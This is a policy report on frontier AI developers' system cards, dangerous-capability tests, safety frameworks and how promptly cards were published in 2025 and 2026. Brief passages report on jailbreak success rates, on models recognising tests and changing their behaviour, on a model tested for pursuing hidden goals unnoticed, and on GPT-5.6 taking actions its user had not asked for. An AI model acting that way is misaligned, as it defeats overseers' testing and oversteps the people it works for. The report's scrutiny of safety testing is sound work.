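# Pre-deployment testing and system card records of frontier AI developers

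## System cards, dangerous-capability tests and the developers that have safety frameworks

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes one of its models, the tests it ran on that model and the safeguards it added. Google and xAI call theirs model cards. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, often publish one around the time of release. For people outside the company, it is usually the best available evidence on whether the developer checked for dangerous abilities before releasing the model, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

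Some of these developers have also published a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the company will test for, which results would cause concern and how the company would respond. Others release frontier models without one. One might expect developers with a framework to test more widely and report more promptly. Checking this requires first defining "system card", "evaluation" and "commitment", because each term covers a wide range of practice.

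### From model cards to system cards

Model cards were originally much smaller documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. They were concerned about uneven performance, such as that of commercial face-recognition systems, which researchers had found to be worse on darker-skinned women only after the systems were in use. The proposed card would list the model's intended and unsuitable uses, test results broken down by group (age, sex, skin type and combinations of these), ethical considerations and caveats. The two sample cards covered a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, and the proposal did not address catastrophic misuse.

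Developers later moved from describing models alone to describing whole systems. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalizing the idea, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product interact, so describing the model alone misses some of it. Meta's 22 system cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank the content they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for a different kind of document. According to the paper, OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 covers the model's abilities and limits, safety tests from before and after deployment, and evaluations by outside groups. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 has safety tests tied to the company's framework and long sections on red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave.

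By 2026 these documents had grown much longer. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. The longest OpenAI card in the collection was for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released around the start of September. System cards typically mix scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks with safety results, and some also cover evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test and change its behavior accordingly. The proportions vary a great deal. Campsie and colleagues found some cards with dozens of quantitative tests and others with a handful, and even where two developers ran the same benchmark, they often used different tools, settings or subsets of the questions. Scores from two cards are therefore hard to compare, though it is much easier to compare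 whether the cards have a section on biological weapons at all.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. It starts with a threat model, which is a description of the harm and a plausible route to it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found three threat models to be the most common in companies' policies: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework described the first as a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a mass-casualty weapon and use it.

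Nobody can test that directly, so testers choose tasks that stand in for it. According to METR, Anthropic measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on a public set of biology questions, checked how well it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and ran uplift trials with novices. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, with the model's help, others attempt it without, and the testers compare how far each group gets. These trials cost more than a question set, but they are a closer test of the real risk, because a model can score well on written questions and still be little use to a beginner who does not know what to ask.

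The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full abilities. A low score may mean that the model is weak, but it may also mean that the testers gave it only one attempt and no tools, or that the model knew the answer and refused to give it. A refusal offers little protection if an attacker can later get around it. Testers therefore give models software tools and repeated attempts, and sometimes use versions trained not to refuse. Seven of the twelve company policies that METR examined in December 2025 included an intention to elicit full capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had such policies, but xAI did not.

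The testers then compare the results with a threshold. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The "Critical" threshold includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Words like "meaningful" leave room for judgment, so two careful teams could disagree about whether the same scores meet the threshold. xAI and the smaller developer Magic lean more on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check, but their value depends on how closely the benchmark relates to the harm.

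The last step is the decision about safeguards and release. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. A system card may cover all of these steps or only the final verdict. If it gives only the verdict, readers cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous capability or the test failed to detect it.

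### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework turns this sequence into a standing policy. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. Later policies typically cover thresholds, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), the timing of tests, and internal or external oversight. All twelve policies in METR's survey covered safeguards at deployment, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

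*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them. Frameworks also change, so a claim that a company followed its framework needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Some changes loosen the policy. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a periodic grading of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as they neared their own red lines.

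### What the companies promised to publish

Two voluntary pledges concern publication. One is the sixth of the commitments that several companies made to the US government in July 2023. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include their safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

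That is a fairly direct promise of something like a system card, but it covers only models "within scope", meaning those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 are among the examples of released models that a new one would have to surpass. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every flagship model since then, but if it means the day of release, a company that launches the second-best model in the world does not have to publish a report. The text also sets no deadline, so a card published two months after the model's release arguably still fulfils the promise.

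The second pledge came from the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed on 21 May 2024 to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments secured by the British and South Korean governments. The signers promised to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to release a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The text, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is looser on openness than the American pledge. Signers agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They also affirmed the existing practice of publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations. They did not specifically promise to publish the results of dangerous-capability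 tests, or to publish anything on release day.

The Seoul definition of a frontier model is wider, though. It includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so the second-best model counts. The signers also made one commitment that anyone can check, which was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

### Who signed and who published

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signers had published a framework. The twenty were the original sixteen and four companies that joined later, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) among the signers that had not published one. METR did not count Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices or IBM's summary of its governance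 practices.

The table covers the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The institute chose them based on their models' standing on a public leaderboard and their continued investment, and it wanted the group to cover three continents.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Own safety framework | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | September 2023 |
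| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2024 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Early 2025 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Early 2025 |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu.ai | None by June 2026 | – |
| Mistral | Yes | None by June 2026 | – |
| Alibaba | No | None by June 2026 | – |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes, since December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

In this report, an adopter is a developer that has published its own safety framework, and a non-adopter is a frontier developer that has not, whether or not it signed the Seoul pledge. Sorting developers by signature would group Mistral and Z.ai with Anthropic, although neither had produced a framework, which was what the pledge was mainly about. The three earliest adopters, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, barely depended on the pledge, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that they had released their frameworks before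 it. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so a company may adopt one simply to comply.

DeepSeek joined the developers that have safety frameworks only days ago. Its policy, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) dates to 3 December, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers. A model in the lowest tier is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download). A model in the highest tier matches or exceeds the frontier, and DeepSeek may release its weights only with written evidence that the model is far enough below the company's red lines. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*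 (2026), the company must also test open-weight candidates without the safeguards of its own online service, since people who download a model can run it without them.

This is a safety framework, though an unusual one, because its tiers depend on what competitors have released. A model in the top tier today might be in the bottom one a year from now with the same abilities. 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek also promised to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The policy is too new to explain anything DeepSeek did earlier, so the company counts as a non-adopter for releases before 3 December 2026.

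All five established adopters in the table belong to American companies, while the other four developers are Chinese or French. A gap in reporting between the two groups might therefore come from the frameworks or from differences in laws, investors and disclosure habits. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations. Comparing one company's reporting before and after it published a framework partly avoids this problem.

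### What outsiders can observe

Four developer practices can be observed publicly: whether the developer publishes a system card for a model, when it publishes the card, which dangers the card covers, and whether the card names outside evaluators. The documentation lag is the number of days between the model's first public availability and the card's publication. Outside evaluators are government institutes, non-profits or firms that tested a model they did not build, and the card may also describe what access they had.

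A developer that publishes no safety report may still have tested its model. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this limit in its own index, since companies control what they disclose and poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, with no details of its scope or timing. The same article cites experts who think Beijing's wariness about AI risks pushes Chinese firms to keep such work private. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers but allowed that the companies could have tested in private.

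The Future of Life Institute could not independently verify what companies reported and had to assume that official documents were truthful. A long system card published promptly is good evidence that a developer reports its testing, but weaker evidence that the testing was sound. This is largely why it matters who else had access to the model.

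## Late and missing system cards at Google and OpenAI in 2025

By the start of 2025, Google and OpenAI both had safety frameworks and had promised governments that they would report publicly on their most powerful models. But between February and April, they made three prominent systems available to the public without system cards. They published cards for two of them weeks later, and OpenAI decided that the third did not need one. The table gives the dates and delays.

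| System | First public access | First system card | First dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February (23 days) | 25 February (23 days) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April (22 days) | 28 April (34 days) |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | None |

These cases became known because critics complained about them, so they are poor evidence of how often the two companies reported late. The companies' explanations are more useful because they show when each company thought its promises applied.

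### Deep Research as a "limited release"

Deep Research takes a question, searches the web for several minutes and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI released it on 2 February 2025 to subscribers on ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan and said subscribers on cheaper plans would get it later (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). The tool ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering) that OpenAI had not yet released on its own.

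Deep Research was a large step up in ability. According to *We're in Deep Research*, a review of the launch, the tool scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the leading model had scored 8.3% ten days earlier. Web access probably explains some of that jump. OpenAI had published a system card for the smaller o3-mini two days before the launch, but it released Deep Research without one and did not publicly explain why.

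Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, regretted the lack of even a brief discussion of red-teaming. OpenAI had written that it would conduct "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks. Brundage could not tell from this whether red-teaming had happened yet, or whether OpenAI would withdraw the tool if later tests went badly.

OpenAI replied the next day with a note on its launch page, which survives in a forum's copy, *OpenAI introduces deep research in ChatGPT* (2025). The company wrote that it had tested the early o3 under its framework before the launch and rated it "Medium" risk, and that it had also run extra tests on web browsing and added new safeguards. It said it would publish a system card when Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, got access.

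The reviewer also asked OpenAI how it understood its obligations. *We're in Deep Research* reports that the company tested models under its framework before even a limited release, but believed it had to publish the results only once a model reached Plus users, free users or outside developers. Under this reading, OpenAI could release a model to Pro subscribers alone, publish none of the results, and still follow its framework in full.

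This distinction has some merit. Pro users were limited to 100 queries a month, which ruled out some kinds of mass misuse, such as flooding the internet with propaganda. The limit did much less to reduce the risk from biological weapons, where the main worry is a few determined people. Anyone with $200 could subscribe, and the review also said that the release was not very limited where the worst dangers were concerned.

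OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, the day Plus users got deep research (Willison, 2025), as it had promised on 3 February. The card was substantial, and its results were more worrying than the single word "Medium" had suggested. OpenAI rated the tool medium in all four areas it then tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. No earlier OpenAI model had reached medium in cybersecurity.

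OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That capability would have meant a "High" rating, and OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards were in place. Pro subscribers had been using the product for 23 days while OpenAI considered it close to the level at which it would have had to withhold it, which an outsider could not have known from the note of 3 February.

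OpenAI may have used part of the delay to improve its testing. It found that the model, which could browse the web, had solved some capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a secret string hidden in a vulnerable system) by finding published solutions. Even when OpenAI counted these contaminated attempts as successes, the tool fell short of the High threshold. OpenAI also reported using the weeks before the wider release for further human and automated testing of selected risks. That work was worthwhile, but it means that some of the testing described in the card took place after paying customers had the product. OpenAI said it had completed the main framework tests before launch, so it could have published a short summary on the first day and the full card later.

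### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experiment"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card, advertising that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The AI policy newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Within days, Google opened the model to all its free users. In a post on X, later reported by TIME, the company said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

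The White House pledge can be read as exempting second-best models, but Google could not easily claim that exemption for this model. Transformer quoted Google's own description of it as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", so the pledge applied even on that narrow reading. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, also noted that Google had agreed to comply with a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in October 2023. The code, too, includes public reporting on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems.

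On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had been tested before release, including through "assurance evaluations", and that documentation was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. A day later Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a fuller explanation, which TIME summarized. She said that the release was "experimental", and that Google put such models out in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, then published a card at the production launch. Google had already offered this model to hundreds of millions of people, too many for a policy that would be reasonable in a trial with a few thousand volunteers.

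Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It has seven pages and a cover. A table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of rivals fills a full page, and other passages describe the training data, chips and software. The safety results consist of five automated measures, each given as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. They include how often the model broke Google's content rules (3.6% less often in text) and the tone of its refusals. According to Google, the main safety limitations were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did.

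The only line on dangerous capabilities is in a list of the kinds of tests Google had run, and it mentions evaluations under the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Google gave no results and did not name the dangers, the thresholds or any outside tester. Readers could not tell whether the model was better than its predecessor at helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In the introduction, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Its previous report of that kind dated from June 2024, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025).

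Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported two explanations that Bankston thought possible. Either Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, and perhaps still had not, or it had finished them but now had a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all users. Google told the reporters that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and that a more complete report would come "once per model family". Bankston worried that this could leave out versions later adapted for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original.

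### What the later Gemini documents added

Google published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, when, according to TIME, it replaced the short card with a 17-page one. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives detailed results, but Google had by then recalculated its scores on AI research tasks and updated those on stealth and related abilities, using new versions of the tests. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level to give early warning.

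Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level, but it set off an alert for the one in cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. The March model solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones in a new set of challenges covering skills such as reconnaissance and staying hidden. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, so it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. The model answered biological, radiological and nuclear questions more accurately and in more detail than its predecessors, but it could not consistently get a user through the hardest steps. It solved 2 of 5 tests of stealth, in which the model must pursue a hidden goal without arousing suspicion.

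These results are fairly reassuring, apart from one clear warning. The public waited 34 days for that warning, which a hospital or a utility might want to know about early.

Google's account of its method is also relevant to Bankston's suspicion. The company wrote that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The alert thresholds are meant to support this inference. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next round of testing will stay below the critical level. It therefore tests "at a regular cadence" and when capabilities jump, but does not commit to a full round of tests on every model before release. Gemini 2.5 did stay below the critical level, as Google had predicted. Under this approach, however, a developer can comply with its safety framework and still release a new model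 before completing dangerous-capability tests on that model.

It is unclear whether Google ran the framework tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, because the results carry no test dates. In the April card, Google wrote that a range of evaluations "were held prior to release" and listed the framework tests among them. In the May version, Google removed "prior to release" from that sentence and described the framework tests in a separate sentence, in the present tense. This may be ordinary editing. Still, a date next to each set of results would have settled the question, which Google had been facing for weeks.

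Some of the April figures changed too. The first card reported that the March model broke content rules 4.2% less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro when given images. In May, the figure for the same model was 0.8%. The corresponding improvement for text grew from 3.6% to 7.0%. Google attributed such differences to new and improved evaluations, which is plausible but suggests that the first figures were imprecise.

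The next version of the model came out on 6 May. Kilpatrick (2025) explained in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that Google released it a couple of weeks early because developers liked the March model so much. The updated card followed three days later. The only dangerous-capability tests Google repeated were some of those on cybersecurity, the area where the alert had gone off. It relied on the March results for the other dangers. This was sensible for a small revision, and readers could judge it for themselves because Google explained which tests it had repeated and why. The promised technical report on the whole family, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out in late June, about three months after the public first got access.

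### The letter from British lawmakers

The dispute resumed on 29 August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, now has 63 signatories, including MPs, peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Its UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

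The signatories demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model, along with the dates of their tests. They rejected the "experimental" defense, writing that a frontier system that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense."

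A Google DeepMind spokesperson responded that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The company also stood by its testing and reporting processes in a statement to Nolan (2025) for *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. The spokesperson added that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". TIME then learned that the institute had received the model only after its public release. Google also named three other outside testers for the first time: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

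The lawmakers' case on timing is weaker than it looks, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing anything and their account omits the results that Google published on 28 April, four months before the letter. Their case on outside testing is stronger. Companies at Seoul had agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Nolan and Kahn asked Google that question in April and got no answer. The April update mentioned external testers without naming them, so the public waited five months for a short list of names.

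Same-day publication may also be the wrong demand, since a rigid rule might push safety staff to rush their tests or spend launch week on paperwork. A deadline of a month after release could produce better documents, but Google had not committed to that or any other deadline. Even with a later deadline for the report, a company would still need to finish its tests before release, as the Seoul signers had promised.

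### GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model"

OpenAI gave a different defense for GPT-4.1. It released the model on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's first Gemini card, and offered it only through its API, which software developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The company told reporters that no system card would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". According to Kahn and Nolan, this was because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

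That was true, but OpenAI did not release o3 and o4-mini until 16 April. On the day GPT-4.1 came out, customers could compare it only with older models, and *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* compared them in detail. The table below gives some of the post's scores. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software faults, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

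| Model | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 66.3% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 46.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 38.0% | 69.5% | 36.7% |
| o1 | 41.0% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| o3-mini | 49.3% | 77.2% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.1 was well behind the reasoning models in science and mathematics. It beat every older OpenAI model in the comparison at fixing software, and OpenAI advertised it as "a leading model for coding". OpenAI was also retiring GPT-4.5 from the API in favor of GPT-4.1 because it said the newer model performed as well or better on many key capabilities and cost much less. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model looks more accurate when the model is compared with the whole industry. On the same coding test, Google's May card listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 70.3%, o3 at 69.1% and the March Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.8%, though the developers used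 different tools and settings.

GPT-4.1 was probably not a frontier model overall, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House pledge, on its narrower reading, clearly required a report on it. The safety argument for labeling it non-frontier is also reasonable. If a company has tested a stronger model and found it safe enough to release, a weaker one should be safe as well. Google reasoned similarly about its May preview.

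But the inference only works if the weaker model is weaker at the abilities that make the danger in question more likely. GPT-4.1 could take in a million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), about eight times as much as GPT-4o, and it was markedly better at working through a large body of code. Both abilities could plausibly help someone looking for weaknesses in software, and an average over many benchmarks can hide such strengths. OpenAI could have addressed the objection in a page by giving GPT-4.1's scores on its cybersecurity and biology tests next to those of o3. Kahn and Nolan noted that GPT-4o's safety evaluation had found certain risks, all below the company's threshold for withholding a model, and that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its stronger successor had crossed that threshold.

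Others started testing GPT-4.1 themselves. CyberScoop reported later in April that SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, had found the model three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its finding also concerns how easily people can misuse the model and doesn't show how much harm they could do with it.

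In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in response to user requests, having originally planned to offer it only to developers. Paying subscribers got the full version, and GPT-4.1 mini became the default small model for all users, including those on the free plan. OpenAI did not publish a system card for this release, although with Deep Research it had treated access for Plus users as the point at which it owed one.

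Instead, OpenAI posted scores on a new website, the Safety Evaluations Hub. VentureBeat (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on standard tests of whether it avoids unsafe answers and 0.86 on harder ones. Against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), it scored 0.96 on human-written attacks but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic set of attacks on which GPT-4o mini and o3 did better. The remaining scores measured factual accuracy and whether the model follows the right instructions when two sets conflict.

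These results measure how reliably the model refuses, not what dangerous capabilities it has. The StrongReject score suggests that a skilled attacker could often get past the refusals. A system card would normally address what the model could then do for the attacker, but OpenAI published nothing on this.

### Who decides what counts

In each of these cases, the company decided for itself whether its promise applied. Google and OpenAI both disputed what counts as a "release". Their definitions excluded a "limited" launch to anyone with $200 and an "experimental" launch to hundreds of millions of free users. The lawmakers' definition, which counts public access as deployment, would remove that excuse. But a company that accepts it could still publish a system card months later unless its promise also includes a deadline.

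"Frontier model" is harder to define. A developer cannot reasonably write 100 pages about every small revision, so some cutoff is necessary. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its own best models, such as o3 and o4-mini, which it released two days later. Taken to its limit, this standard would let a company that keeps its strongest model in-house describe everything it sells as behind the frontier. It would also let a series of cheaper models improve for years without a system card, as long as each stayed a little behind the flagship. Comparing each new model with the last documented one would avoid both problems. Under that test, GPT-4.1 would have needed at least a short card, since it outperformed GPT-4o across the board.

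Practice improved somewhat during 2025. TIME reported in late August that, unlike Deep Research, GPT-5 and other recent OpenAI launches had come with same-day safety reports. It also noted that xAI had still published none for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) in July for Deep Research's successor, an agent that can also operate a web browser. These OpenAI products were all flagships, so they don't show how the company would treat another model it considered second-tier.

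Google was more cautious with Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before answering. When it announced the mode in May 2025, Google wrote in its blog post *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" before making it widely available. Google also dropped from its model card the promise of separate dangerous-capability reports at regular intervals, and put the results in the card itself, where readers are more likely to find them. The lawmakers asked Google for a definition of deployment and a timetable for future reports, but its public reply contained neither.

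## Release dates and system card dates in 2026

A list of releases chosen by a fixed rule would be a better guide to how often system cards come out late than the well-known cases from 2025, which are a poor one. The log below takes up to two flagship releases from each of four adopters (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) between December 2025 and November 2026. Where a developer had more than two candidates, releases with exact dates for both the launch and the card took priority. A negative lag means the card came out before the general public could use the model.

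| Model | First public access (2026) | First system card | Lag | First dangerous-capability results | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | 9 June | 0 days | 9 June | 319 pages |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July, after a limited preview from 26 June | 26 June | −13 days | 26 June | At least 79 pages (July version) |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Planned for the days after 3 September, when limited access began | 3 September | Slightly negative | 3 September | About 28,000 words |
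| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | February | February | Unknown | February | At least 8 pages |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April | 28 April | 20 days | 28 April | At least 156 pages |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 9 July | 9 July | 0 days | 9 July | At least 111 pages |

For four of the six releases, the developer published a card on or before the first day of public access. Meta published its card 20 days late, and Google's dates are not precise enough to show whether its card was on time. This record looks better than that of February to April 2025, when OpenAI and Google each published a card for a prominent product about three weeks after release and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1.

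Six releases is a small sample, though, and favoring releases with exact dates probably makes the developers look more punctual than they are, since a company that dates its documents carefully may also be more likely to publish them on time. The improvement may also be partly due to California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model.

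### Muse Spark's 20 days

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs, on its website and in its app on 8 April. In the launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta wrote that the model fell "within safe margins across all frontier risk categories we measured". A second post that day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports, which Meta said would cover its test results, its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it was still working on.

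Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April on its first page, although both posts refer to it as if readers could already open it. The 20-day gap between launch and report is not certain, because Meta could have edited the posts later or may have put up an earlier version of the report at launch, but the date on the document is still the best evidence.

The report added that, without safeguards, Muse Spark met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", which is consistent with the "safe margins" it cited on 8 April. In the launch post, Meta credited its filters and training for the model's refusals but did not say that the model would have met the threshold without them, which matters if someone finds a way around the safeguards.

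The report also found that an automated attacker that adapted its prompts over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's launch post had already disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had ever observed, and that this may have affected the model's behavior in "a small subset" of alignment tests. The report specified that the subset was 3 of 20 tests.

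Meta describes the report as recording the tests it ran before deployment and the evidence behind its launch decision. If that is accurate, the delay came from writing and approval, and Meta could have published a page of results on release day. Three months later, on 9 July, Fortune (2026) covered the release of Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which is more than 100 pages long, has the same date.

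### How the definition of release changes the lag

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 before the model's public release, roughly the opposite of what it had done with Deep Research. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a limited preview, starting on 26 June, for a small group of trusted partners. The US government had asked for this restriction and knew who the partners were. OpenAI released the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day and promised an updated card for general availability. The updated *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, so the log uses that date as the first day of public access.

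There are therefore two possible starting dates and two possible cards, and the lag depends on the pairing.

| Clock starts at | Lag to the preview card (26 June) | Lag to the updated card (9 July) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview, 26 June | 0 days | 13 days |
| General availability, 9 July | −13 days | 0 days |

GPT-5.6's preview system card came out 13 days before the model's public release, and its final card came out 13 days after the first partner got access. OpenAI's disclosure could therefore be described as 13 days early or 13 days late. "Early" seems fairer because the preview card was already a full document. It gave the model's ratings under OpenAI's framework and disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions its user had not asked for. People thinking of building on the model had almost two weeks to read this before the public release.

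The July card did contain new information, however. OpenAI opened the preview card with the five most important things to know about the models, and in the July card it added a sixth, that the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI conceded that this would get in the way of some legitimate users. This information concerns a wide release, so a card written for a few dozen partners might reasonably omit it. Publishing a card at each stage is a better solution than arguing over which stage counts.

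GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to general availability without a public preview. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a public preview in 2025, and Google published the model's first card after that preview but before the production launch. Whether the card was on time therefore depends on which of the two dates counts as the release.

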